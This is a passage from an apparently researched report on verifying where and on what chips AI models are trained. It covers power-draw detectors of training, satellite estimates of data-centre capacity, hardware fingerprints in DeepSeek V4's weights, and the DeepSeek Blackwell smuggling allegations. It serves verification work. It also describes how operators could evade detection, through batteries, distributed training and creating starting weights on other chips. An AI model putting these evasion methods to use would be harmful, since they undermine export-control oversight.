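Monfared and colleagues studied another method, for a verifier who trusts neither the server nor the GPU. The verifier sends the GPU computing puzzles and times the answers. A chip that is busy with other work, or whose memory is full, should answer more slowly. The delay can indicate how heavily the chip is in use, but not whether it is doing training or inference, and the operator has to agree to run the puzzles.

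| Method | Access needed | What the verifier has to trust | Meaning of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telemetry classifier | Software on each server, or readings from the cloud company | The readings, the connection and the monitoring program | The work looks like training |
| Current probe with a classifier | Entry to the server room, and a protected probe on the GPU's power cable | The probe, and that the classifier works on this hardware | The work looks like training |
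| Current probe with declared work | The same, plus supervised recordings of every permitted kind of work | The probe and the recordings | The work is not what the operator declared |
| Timed puzzles | A network connection, and an operator who runs the puzzles | That the intended chip is answering | The chip is busier or fuller than expected |

Telemetry is by far the easiest to extend to thousands of chips, because the sensors are already installed. Probes would be expensive to install on every GPU, and Kimpson did not test whether one probe could monitor several. A verifier could instead put probes on a random sample of GPUs. If a training run used 5% of a site's chips, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the same arithmetic as for inspections. But this works only if the operator doesn't know which chips have probes, and that would be hard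 to hide from the people who maintain the servers.

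## Recognising training from outside the data centre

One meter on the cable that supplies a whole data centre could replace thousands of probes, and nobody would have to open a server to install it. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026), Kimpson, Baker and Graham tested this idea on simulated data. Their detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. An observer without a meter can still estimate the number of chips by counting cooling fans in satellite images, but can't tell who made the chips.

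### A model of the whole site

In the researchers' model, a training run's power draw rises and falls in a regular cycle of two-thirds of a second to two seconds. Power is high for 55% to 80% of the cycle and about 30% lower for the rest. A run that draws 100 megawatts (MW) at its peak would swing between about 100 and 70 MW roughly once a second.

In the model, inference has an average load of half the peak, with large random fluctuations and short bursts when new prompts arrive. Users' requests start and finish at different times, so no regular pattern lasts long.

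In the simulated site, one main job takes 90% of the peak AI power, and eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs share the other 10%. The main job is a training run in one version of the site and inference in the innocent version. The detector therefore has to tell whether the main job is training when smaller training jobs are running in both versions.

The simulated meter reads the site's total power 20 times a second, with random errors of about 0.5%. Lighting and other steady loads hardly affect the result because they raise every reading by about the same amount. A slower meter would also work if it took at least two readings a second and averaged each over no more than half a second. Averaging over a full second reduced detection to 32%, because each reading then covered about one complete cycle of high and low power, which nearly cancelled the signal.

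### Following a rhythm that drifts

One overheating chip or congested link can slow every chip in a training run, so the rhythm changes over time. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately. The researchers instead adapted a method that physicists and engineers use in sonar and in searches for gravitational waves:

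1. Divide the five-minute recording into 36 overlapping windows of 16 seconds.
2. In each window, measure how strongly the power varies at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. Calculate each frequency's contrast, which is the natural logarithm of its strength divided by the median strength in that window.
4. Choose one frequency in each window so that the resulting path has the highest possible score. The path can move to other frequencies but loses a point for every step it moves.

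score = (sum of contrasts along the path − steps moved) / number of windows

Suppose the training rhythm is four times as strong as the median in every window. Its contrast is then ln 4, or about 1.39, which is also its score if the rhythm stays steady. If the rhythm moves by one step 18 times, the score falls by 18/36 = 0.5, to 0.89. The researchers set the alarm threshold at about 0.91, which only 1% of innocent recordings exceeded. An example recording of inference scored 0.73.

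The detector found every run when the drift was small or moderate, and 96% of runs at the largest drift tested. It still found every run when the main run's share of the AI load was reduced from 90% to 20%. But smaller training and fine-tuning jobs made up the rest of the load in that test, so it doesn't show that the detector would find a run using 20% of the power at a site that mostly serves users. In a separate test, unrelated work made up half of the load, and three other detection rules caught every run.

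### Watching for longer

A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous monitoring. A day contains 288 five-minute recordings, so a site that is not training models would set off about three false alarms a day.

The researchers therefore combined the evidence from successive recordings. For each one, they calculated p, roughly the share of 5,000 innocent recordings that scored at least as high. They then multiplied a running total by 1/(2√p) and raised an alarm when the total passed 1,000. A score that only 1 in 100 innocent recordings would reach multiplies the total by 5, while a typical innocent score multiplies it by about 0.7. The effect of an isolated coincidence therefore fades, but repeated suspicious recordings soon raise an alarm. This kept the false-alarm rate at about 0.1% over a whole day.

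Longer observation matters most when the operator is trying to hide the training. The researchers tested eight general ways of hiding it, and in most cases the detector still found at least 95% of training runs within five minutes. The table shows the two strategies that worked best against the detector.

| Length of observation | Runs detected, best hiding strategy | Runs detected, second-best strategy |
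|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 27% | 45% |
| 1 hour | 44% | 68% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 100% |
| 1 day | 87% | 100% |

The five-minute figures are for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and the others for about 0.1%. Watching for much longer would not catch most of the 13% of runs that went undetected for a day, because the evidence from them did not build up over time.

Hiding training this well takes much more computation. In an experiment with a language model of only 30 million parameters, the best strategy needed 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after tuning. At 81%, a six-week run would take about eleven weeks on the same chips. The figure for a frontier model could be quite different, and an operator might find a strategy that needs less computation.

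These results are more encouraging than Scher and Thiergart (2024) expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, they thought classifying chip activity from power use would probably be difficult if a government was trying to defeat the check.

### What has been measured

All the detection results come from simulated power readings. The simulation of training uses figures from published measurements, but the researchers built the simulation of inference themselves and did not check it against real readings. They used a single A100, an older Nvidia chip, to measure the overhead of hiding training. They could not test the detector properly on that chip, because a chip working alone doesn't have to wait for others, so its training rhythm changed its power draw by only about 0.4%.

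Real power readings from whole data centres are hard to obtain because companies keep them private. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) includes measurements taken from H100 chips ten times a second, but its figures for a whole data centre are also modelled.

*Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, a power company in Virginia. Dominion's engineers found a regular oscillation of about 0.4 cycles per second and first mistook it for a grid stability problem. Changing workloads at data centres were causing it. Such an oscillation can therefore be strong enough for grid instruments to record, although this doesn't show how often a detector would correctly identify training.

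### Why coordination makes training visible

Inference may use smaller groups of synchronised servers than training, so its power swings are smaller, according to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026).

If 10,000 chips each raise or lower their power draw by 200 W in unison, the site's power changes by 2 MW. If they do so independently, most of the swings cancel out and the total typically varies by only about 20 kW. The total swing grows in proportion to the number of chips when they are synchronised, but only with the square root of that number when they are independent.

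Loosely coordinated training is harder to detect because its chips or groups of chips don't all compute and wait at the same times. In one simulation of such a run, three detection rules correctly identified 47%, 59% and 100% of recordings as training. A company could also divide a run among several data centres. Scher and Thiergart expect such distributed training to improve, which is one reason they would rather track chips than search for secret data centres.

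### Batteries and other loads

Batteries can hide the rhythm in a data centre's power draw by supplying power when the chips need more and recharging when they need less. A data centre may install them innocently, because sudden swings in demand can disturb the grid. *EasyRider* describes a power supply that smooths abrupt changes in a server rack's power draw over 30 seconds or more.

Ordinary backup batteries are less suitable for smoothing power demand. They typically last only minutes and are not meant for repeated smoothing, according to *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026). A site therefore needs dedicated storage to smooth the demand of a large training run.

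A verifier with access to the site could place a meter between the battery and the chips. The meter could also go on the battery itself, because a battery that cancels the training rhythm has to charge and discharge at the same rhythm. But if the batteries are inside the server racks, the verifier has to get much closer to the chips.

Grid rules may also weaken the signal. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the American utility Southern Company limits a site's power variations to 10 MW at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 cycles per second. A 200 MW site could still vary by around 5% of its load, which would be easy to see with the simulated meter.

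Some other loads cause false alarms because they have a rhythm that looks like training. The three detection rules wrongly flagged at least 97% of recordings from each of five non-training loads. These loads included inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a chip's power controller switching up and down. An alarm therefore shows only that the site's load has a rhythm like that of training, and the verifier needs other evidence to establish what the chips are doing.

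A meter is also a poor measure of how much computation has taken place, because the energy needed for each operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's settings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that an operator could hide a large amount of work within a plausible energy total. Further checks could narrow the uncertainty considerably, but some depend on measurements that nobody can yet make reliably at a working site.

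### Who could obtain the readings

With the operator's cooperation, a verifier could install its own sealed meter and choose where to put it. The operator would not have to reveal its code or data.

A grid company may already have suitable instruments where the site connects to the grid. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe grid recorders that report 30 or 60 times a second, which is fast enough for this method. But a grid meter may combine several buildings, and it misses power generated on site. It also can't always distinguish a drop in computing from a switch to backup power.

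Ordinary hourly readings are too infrequent to show the rhythm. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training looks like a steady industrial load at that timescale, while inference rises and falls with users' daily and weekly habits. A constant load for six weeks would be consistent with training, but a server room processing a long queue of documents could look the same.

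Without consent, a foreign government would need an informant, access to the grid company's systems or its own hidden meter. Chinese grid companies are state-owned, so they are unlikely to help an American investigation. Sensors elsewhere on a grid can detect a large load suddenly disconnecting, but it is much harder to distinguish one training run's pattern of power use from that of all the other customers.

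### What satellites can see

A satellite image can show whether a building is a data centre and roughly how much power it could use, but it can't show a rhythm that repeats every second, because it captures a single moment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three main clues: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. In China, the substation is often in its own building.

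Images can also show whether the equipment is running. At Huawei's data centre in Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, images showed water vapour above the cooling towers and coloured streaks from moving fans (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). At an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, snow in some of the fan openings suggested that those cooling units were idle, since warm air would have melted it (Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei*).

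Thermal images could provide similar evidence by showing which equipment is warm. Epoch AI sometimes takes them with drones, but a drone has to fly near the site. Each pixel in a thermal image from America's Landsat satellites covers an area about 100 metres across, so these images are better at showing a warm campus than an individual cooling unit. Neither kind of image can distinguish training from inference, because both workloads produce heat.

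Construction records help date a site and plan later observations. A local government announced that the acceptance filing for one of the Horinger buildings had been completed around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install servers and estimated that the building would be operating in late December.

Company announcements are less reliable than satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares the two for a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In April 2025, the developer announced that the steel structures were complete, but a satellite image from earlier that month showed that the foundations were unfinished.

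An investigator also has to find the right building. Ulanqab had attracted 84 data-centre projects by the end of 2025, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Epoch AI thinks ByteDance may own and use the chips at one campus there, which belongs to the data-centre company VNET, but marks both claims as speculative (*VNET Bayin Ulanqab*).

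### From cooling equipment to a number of chips

Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, is a useful test because its declared number of GPUs is public. The estimate below assumes that they are all H100s.

1. **Estimate the site's power from its cooling equipment.** Analysts count the cooling units and fans in an image and compare their sizes with manufacturers' specifications. For Colossus, the Federation of American Scientists reports a range of about 200 to 500 MW.
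2. **Remove the power used for cooling and other facilities.** Epoch AI usually assumes that a site of this kind needs 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment. Dividing by 1.4 leaves 143 to 357 MW.
3. **Calculate the power needed for each chip.** A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14% for other computing equipment, which gives about 1.45 kilowatts.
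4. **Divide the available power by the power per chip.** The result is between about 98,000 and 246,000 H100s.

The declared number is 200,000, so the method gives the right order of magnitude, but its highest estimate is two and a half times its lowest. Using the published capacity of 300 MW instead gives about 147,000 chips, roughly a quarter too few. The estimate also depends on the type of chip. A rack of 72 B200s draws about 120 kW, so with the same 14% allowance, the site could power only 75,000 to 188,000 of them.

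Epoch AI says its estimates of computing power capacity are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. Errors can be much larger if analysts misidentify the equipment. When Epoch AI mistook the cooling units at a Microsoft data centre for another type, its model gave an implausible estimate of 1.5 GW. Estimates are more reliable when they combine several sources. For the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW.

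Electricity bills can also be used to estimate a computing centre's power use. China Mobile's centre in Hohhot paid about 290 million yuan for electricity in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*. China Daily reports a price of 0.32 yuan per kilowatt-hour at another computing centre in the area. At that price, the bill would cover 906 million kilowatt-hours, an average of 103 MW over the year.

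Data centres typically use 60% to 80% of their capacity on average (Epoch AI), so this would imply a capacity of about 129 to 172 MW. Using the same assumptions as for Colossus, that could power 63,000 to 85,000 H100s. If the centre really paid 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour, all these estimates would be a fifth lower. An electricity contract is usually even less informative than a bill, because it may reserve power for buildings that are still empty.

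### Why power cannot identify the chip

Epoch AI estimates that the computing equipment at Alibaba's Zhangbei site can use 169 MW and the equipment at Huawei's Horinger site 170 MW. But it estimates Zhangbei's computing power at 32,000 H100-equivalents and Horinger's at 81,000, because it assumes that Zhangbei uses the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed for China, and that Horinger uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C.

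The estimate for Zhangbei would change greatly if it held other Nvidia chips:

| Chip assumed at Zhangbei | Approximate number of chips | Computing power in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | 213,000 | 32,000 |
| H100 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| B200 | 89,000 | 203,000 |

Cooling equipment and electricity use don't show which company made the chips in a data centre. A cooling tower removes heat in the same way whether it comes from an Nvidia chip or a Huawei one, and an electricity meter records only how much power the chips use. An image taken while workers were unloading servers might help identify the chips, but they are normally indoors or inside closed boxes.

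Epoch AI therefore usually infers the chip type from the owner, the date the building opened and estimates of which chips that owner had bought. This is reasonable for a company with well-documented purchases, but much less useful for finding smuggled chips, because smugglers hide the purchases that the method relies on. If a Chinese company had publicly bought Ascends and secretly bought B200s, Epoch AI would probably identify its new data centre as a Huawei site.

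## Inferring the training hardware from a released model

In February 2026, a senior US official said that DeepSeek would remove "technical indicators" that might reveal its use of American chips. DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download them and look for such indicators without visiting a data centre. Will DePue did this in November, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, and found traces of Blackwell chips in DeepSeek's newest models. The traces are strong evidence that Blackwell chips created the models' starting weights, but weaker evidence that Blackwell chips trained the models.

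### What the official may have meant

Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reported that the official believes DeepSeek "will remove" the indicators. The story doesn't define the indicators, and the official declined to say how the government had obtained its information. Other outlets changed the wording. A summary that Arab News printed with the story says "could remove", and Brandsit's *DeepSeek has broken the embargo* refers to "technical signatures" in the model itself.

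The phrase could cover several things:

- statements about the chips in DeepSeek's technical report
- code written for a particular chip
- settings or logs that name the hardware
- numerical traces in the weights
- labels, serial numbers or monitoring data at the data centre

Nobody has publicly confirmed which of these, if any, the official meant. The official more likely meant something in the release than something at the data centre, because DeepSeek was about to release the model, but this is a guess.

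### Clues in a release

To release a model, a developer has to publish the weights and enough information to run them. Everything else is optional.

| Part of the release | What it may reveal | Training or inference | How a developer could hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical report | Type and number of chips, and GPU-hours | Either | Leave the details out |
| Source code | Routines written for one family of chips | Mostly inference | Withhold or rewrite the routines |
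| Number format of the weights | Chips that handle the format efficiently | Mostly inference | Convert the weights to another format |
| Configuration files | Software versions and how to divide the model among chips | Mostly inference | Edit a text file |
| Training logs | Chip names, speeds and memory use | Training | Keep them private |
| Traces of the starting weights | The kind of chip that created them | The start of training | Create them on another chip |

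Training logs would be the most useful documents because they record the training itself, and a false chip name might not match the recorded speeds. But developers rarely publish their logs, and a careful developer could alter both the chip name and the speeds.

A report that doesn't name the training hardware is weak evidence that the developer used smuggled chips. A developer with smuggled chips has a reason to leave the hardware out, but so does one that wants to keep its methods from competitors.

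### What DeepSeek disclosed about V4

DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 models on 24 April 2026, two months after the official's statement. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and V4-Flash has 284 billion. In describing the training set-up, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives the amount of data, the batch sizes and the learning rates, but not the type or number of chips. For V3, DeepSeek had disclosed that it used 2,048 H800s.

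Indirect clues in DeepSeek's report suggest that Nvidia GPUs did at least some of the training. DeepSeek describes giving each "SM" its own memory buffer during the backward pass. SMs are the streaming multiprocessors inside an Nvidia GPU, and only training has a backward pass. DeepSeek also mentions "our GPU cluster" when describing post-training, the later stages that refine a model, but calls Huawei's chips NPUs. These clues don't indicate which generation of GPU it used, and they are consistent with the H800s it already had.

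Another routine uses "thread-block clusters", a feature that Nvidia introduced with Hopper, so it can't run on older Nvidia chips. But Blackwell also has the feature, and the routine is for generating text, so it provides little evidence about which chips trained the model.

V4's number format doesn't show that the model was trained on Blackwell chips. Most of its weights are in FP4, which uses 4 bits per number, and Blackwell chips can multiply FP4 numbers directly, unlike Hopper chips. But DeepSeek introduced FP4 only in post-training, and converted the weights to the 8-bit format FP8 for the training calculations, which Hopper chips can also do. FP4 also helps with inference on older chips, because smaller weights take less time to read from memory.

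V4 wasn't too large for DeepSeek's older hardware either. A common estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is:

operations = 6 × parameters used per token × number of tokens

V4-Pro uses only 49 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. If each of the 2,048 H800s sustained 4 × 10^14 operations per second, training would take about four and a half months. DeepSeek released V4 sixteen months after V3, so it could have trained V4-Pro without any Blackwells.

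### Support for Huawei chips

DeepSeek says it tested one of V4's main techniques, a way of dividing the model among chips, on both Nvidia GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips. According to eHangzhou's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026), this was the first time DeepSeek had included both in the same hardware tests. The technique made ordinary inference 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast. DeepSeek published the code only for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

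News reports disagree about whether Huawei's chips also trained V4. Fortune (2026) wrote that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips for training. But The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, citing Reuters, reported that the claim came from Huawei and covered only part of V4-Flash's training. DeepSeek did not specify whether it had also used Nvidia chips. The Daily Star's account is more specific and fits the technical report better. The South China Morning Post reported that Huawei called its Ascend systems "fully adapted" to V4 for inference, and that leading Chinese models still relied on American chips for training.

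Engineers can adapt a finished model to run on many kinds of chip, whichever kind trained it. V4's support for Ascend therefore shows that it can run on those chips, not that it was trained on them. Even if Huawei's claim about training is true, Blackwells could have done the rest of V4-Flash's training and all of V4-Pro's.

### Why different chips give different answers

A model's answers can reveal more about hardware than its documentation does, because different kinds of chip round numbers differently. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of each step, so the order of the steps can change the final result.

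Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it gets 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

Accelerators divide long sums among many units and combine the results in different orders. The software may also choose a different routine for each kind of chip. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) includes an example in which a sum of 10,000 products should equal exactly 1. An A100 returns about 0.99999994 and an H100 about 0.99999905.

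Such small differences usually don't affect the text. But when two possible next words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model produces. Wimbauer and colleagues asked the same model on two systems whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "Yes" was 38% on a system with an A100 and 56% on one with an H100, so the most likely answer changed. The two systems also used different software, which probably contributed to the difference.

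The differences can identify a chip only if they are consistent. *How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature* describes tests of inference on dozens of set-ups. In nearly all cases, repeating the inference with the same settings gave results that were identical to the last bit.

### Identifying the chip that is running a model

In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) used these differences to identify hardware remotely. They ran a model on several kinds of GPU, sent the same requests to each, and trained a classifier on the returned probabilities. A customer could use this to check whether a cloud company was providing the H100s it had promised.

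Wimbauer and colleagues identified the GPU and software using only the text of a model's answers. They tested 30 combinations of GPU and software with four kinds of prompt, including yes-or-no questions and requests to repeat a sentence 100 times. When the model always chose the most likely word, as few as 113 prompts were enough to identify both.

| Study and access | What the classifier had to identify | Accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
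|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: known model, with probabilities | 18 combinations of three GPUs, number formats and software | 83.9% | 5.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues: known model on commercial-style serving software | 16 combinations of two GPUs, number formats and software | 99.1% | 6.3% |
| Zhang and colleagues: unfamiliar language models, with probabilities | Four number formats | 23% to 60% | 25% |
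| Wimbauer and colleagues: known model, text only, most likely word | Three GPUs | 100% | 33% |
| Wimbauer and colleagues: known model, text only, some randomness | Three GPUs | 58% to 78% | 33% |

The classifier's 100% result applies only to matching new answers with earlier ones from the same 30 systems. An investigator would need the same model and a reference system for every likely chip, including Huawei's. Chips with similar designs can also be impossible to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish two older Nvidia GPUs, the RTX 8000 and RTX 2080 Ti.

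The number of requests a server processes together, called the batch size, also affects the rounding. When Wimbauer and colleagues tested the classifier on a batch size that was not in its training data, it identified the right GPU 68% to 97% of the time, depending on the model.

Monfared and colleagues point out that rounding identifies a kind of GPU, not an individual one. It can help show that a server contains H100s, but it can't replace a device key.

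The larger problem is that these methods identify the chips now running the model, not the ones that trained it. Anyone can download V4-Flash and run it on H100s, and a perfect test would then identify H100s. If DeepSeek runs its own service on Ascends, the same test would identify Ascends, whichever chips were used for training.

Rounding affects training too, so the training chips must slightly influence the finished weights. An auditor could look for that influence by rerunning part of the training on each kind of chip and checking which one exactly reproduces the original result. DeepSeek designed V4's training routines to be repeatable, which would make this easier. But the auditor would need DeepSeek's training data, its code and copies of the model from before and after that part of the training. A normal release doesn't include all of these.

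### Traces of the starting weights

DePue looked instead at the beginning of training, when the weights are random-looking numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Software generates the starting weights from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same weights if the rest of the set-up is the same.
2. On a GPU, many threads generate these numbers at once and take turns filling in the weights. The number of threads can depend on how many SMs the chip has. An H800 has 132, a B200 has 148, and the version of Blackwell in Nvidia's GB200 systems has 152.
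3. Training changes the weights but leaves a faint resemblance to their starting values.
4. The investigator recreates the starting weights for many seeds and numbers of threads, and looks for the combination that best matches the finished model.

The number of threads affects the weights because each thread produces its own sequence. With four threads taking turns, the first supplies weights 1, 5 and 9. With five threads, it supplies weights 1, 6 and 11. The same seed therefore produces different values from the fifth weight onwards.

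Even a very faint resemblance can be convincing, because a model has so many weights. The correlation between two unrelated sets of *n* numbers is typically about 1/√*n*, which is 0.0002 for 25 million weights. A correlation of 0.01 would be hard to notice in a small sample, but here it would be 50 times the typical chance value, or 50 "sigma".

*SeedPrints* offers some independent support for the idea. It describes how a model's random starting weights give it small biases that can still identify its seed after training, though it uses these biases to trace related models, not chips.

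DePue found that V4-Flash matched the B200 or the newer B300, which have the same number of SMs. V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, while V3 matched Hopper. Four newer models from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group also matched Blackwell.

Owen (2026) notes in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* that the whole finding depends on the inferred number of threads. The evidence for that number is strong. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations, where the best match by chance should reach about 8 sigma, but the strongest match for each of the six models was between 49 and 1,385 sigma. DePue also reproduced the match for V4-Flash on a physical Blackwell chip. The only alternative DePue identified was specially configured AMD hardware, which tests ruled out for V4-Flash and which DePue considers very unlikely for V4-Pro.

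### From the starting weights to the training

Creating the starting weights takes a tiny fraction of the computation that training does. A developer could create them on one rented B200 and then train the model on thousands of H800s. DePue acknowledges that the trace is evidence, but not proof, that Blackwells did the training. The Tom's Hardware headline *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* leaves out that distinction.

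The chips that create a model's initial weights are probably usually the same kind that train it. The program that starts a training run normally creates the weights too, and moving them from another kind of chip would be extra work for no obvious benefit. The method also agreed with the developer's public account of its hardware for all 24 models that DePue could check. If developers used different kinds of chips for 12% of models, the chance of 24 matches would be only about 5%. But this calculation treats the models as independent, and several may come from the same developer. Companies that announce their hardware may also differ from those with something to hide.

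A developer can also change chips partway through training. Most of the weights in Moonshot's Kimi K2.7-Code began on Hopper chips, but a small part matches the B200 or B300, which are Blackwell chips. If a company continued training an old Hopper model on Blackwells, the old weights would still match Hopper. DePue's Hopper results for recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and others therefore don't show that those companies have no Blackwells.

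DePue estimates that training V4-Pro on Blackwells would have taken 2,000 to 2,500 chips for two to three months, and that training V4-Flash would have taken 1,000 to 1,500 for six to eight weeks. These estimates assume that all the training ran on one kind of chip.

The trace does not show where the chips were, because a B200 in Malaysia and one in Inner Mongolia would create the same starting weights from the same seed and settings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also matches Blackwell, but the US government says Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

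Nothing connects DePue's method to the official's "technical indicators". If the official did mean this trace, DeepSeek failed to remove it. Removing it from a finished model would be difficult, because a faint pattern across millions of weights can survive small random changes. A developer could easily avoid it in the next model by creating the starting weights on an ordinary processor or an older GPU, which would take very little time compared with the training. Since DePue has published the method, later Chinese models may be much less informative than V4.

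## Applying the methods to DeepSeek's Inner Mongolia data centre

The allegation that DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia came from anonymous sources, and most of it still depends on them. The trace in V4's weights now supports one part of it, that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. The US government has not publicly said which building it means or how it knows.

### How the allegation developed

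According to Asia Times, a senior State Department official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to obtain banned high-end Nvidia chips, including H100s, through shell companies in South-East Asia. This accusation came before any that involved Blackwell chips.

On 10 December 2025, the technology news site The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwells. It cited six people with knowledge of the matter. Combining its account with the summary in The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*, the alleged smuggling worked like this:

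1. Suppliers lawfully shipped the servers to data centres in South-East Asia.
2. Nvidia or its partners installed and tested them.
3. Dealers then took the servers apart.
4. The dealers brought the pieces into China, deceiving customs about what they were.
5. Somebody reassembled the servers at Chinese sites.

DeepSeek had been buying Nvidia chips through indirect channels for two years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Brought in Through Indirect Channels as Individual Components*.

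Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) reports that the inspectors were from equipment companies, not the government. They would have had no reason to suspect anything, because the servers were genuine and in the expected place. In the Super Micro case, an inspector could have exposed the alleged replicas by switching one on, but every server in the DeepSeek case would have passed that test. Only a later check could have revealed that they were gone.

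The US government made its own accusation on 23 February 2026, when a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and that the chips were "likely clustered" at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government had learned this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Reuters wrote that the training could violate US export controls.

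Reuters did not name the model, but said DeepSeek might release it as soon as the following week. No major release came that soon. DeepSeek previewed V4 two months later, so V4 is the most likely candidate. However, V4 consists of two models, and the official may have meant only one of them.

### Did DeepSeek deny it?

Park (2026), in *DeepSeek's 1GW Ulanqab Pivot Signals China's Sovereign Compute Escalation*, writes that DeepSeek "has denied the allegations", but gives no quotation, date or source. DeepSeek did not respond when Reuters asked about the chips in February, and it had not replied to questions about its planned data centre when Bloomberg published its story on the plan in July.

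Park may have confused DeepSeek with Nvidia, which denied the December report, according to ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*. DeepSeek has not offered a different account of its hardware either. News outlets have widely reported that it trains on Huawei's Ascend chips, but Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* found no such disclosure in DeepSeek's model cards or technical reports. Unless someone produces a dated statement from DeepSeek, it is safer to say that the company has not answered the allegation.

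DeepSeek's silence is weak evidence, because the company would have reason to stay quiet if it had smuggled the chips, but also if it had rented them abroad and didn't want to lose its supplier.

Nvidia said it had seen no substantiated evidence of, and received no tips about, "phantom data centers" that smugglers built to deceive it and then moved elsewhere. It called such smuggling "far-fetched" but promised to pursue any tip. The word "denied" overstates this reply, which covered only what Nvidia had seen of one smuggling method. DeepSeek could have obtained Blackwells in another way. Nvidia declined to comment in February, and Huang's admission to senators in December 2026 concerned smuggling in general.

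The Chinese embassy in Washington complained to Reuters in general terms about export controls and the politicising of trade, but neither confirmed nor denied that DeepSeek had the chips. The Commerce Department, which would have to act on any violation, did not respond.

### What officials did next

In June 2026, it emerged that the United States had nearly put DeepSeek on the Entity List, a blacklist of organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) reports that the White House held back to avoid raising tensions with China. The reported grounds were DeepSeek's help to the Chinese military and intelligence services, so the episode adds little to the evidence about Blackwells. But it suggests that the lack of a public penalty may be due to diplomatic concerns rather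 than a weak case.

Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, later faced a similar accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that Moonshot had used restricted Nvidia chips and cited American intelligence, according to *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026). Unemployment Labs noted in November that neither officials nor the press had published technical evidence for the claims about either company.

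### The existing site and the planned one

DeepSeek is also planning a much larger data centre in Inner Mongolia, and the two are easy to confuse. ServerNews' *DeepSeek построит собственный гигаваттный ИИ ЦОД во Внутренней Монголии* (2026), for example, describes the new project and then mentions the American claim about Blackwells in the same region.

| | Existing site | Planned site |
|---|---|---|
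| Place | Somewhere in Inner Mongolia | Ulanqab, about 350 km north-west of Beijing |
| Status | In use by February 2026, according to the US official | Partly running by late 2027 or early 2028, according to unnamed sources |
| Size | Not public | About 1 GW |
| Chips | Blackwells, according to the official | At least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DTs, and others not yet known |
| Work | Training, according to the official | Inference on the Huawei chips |

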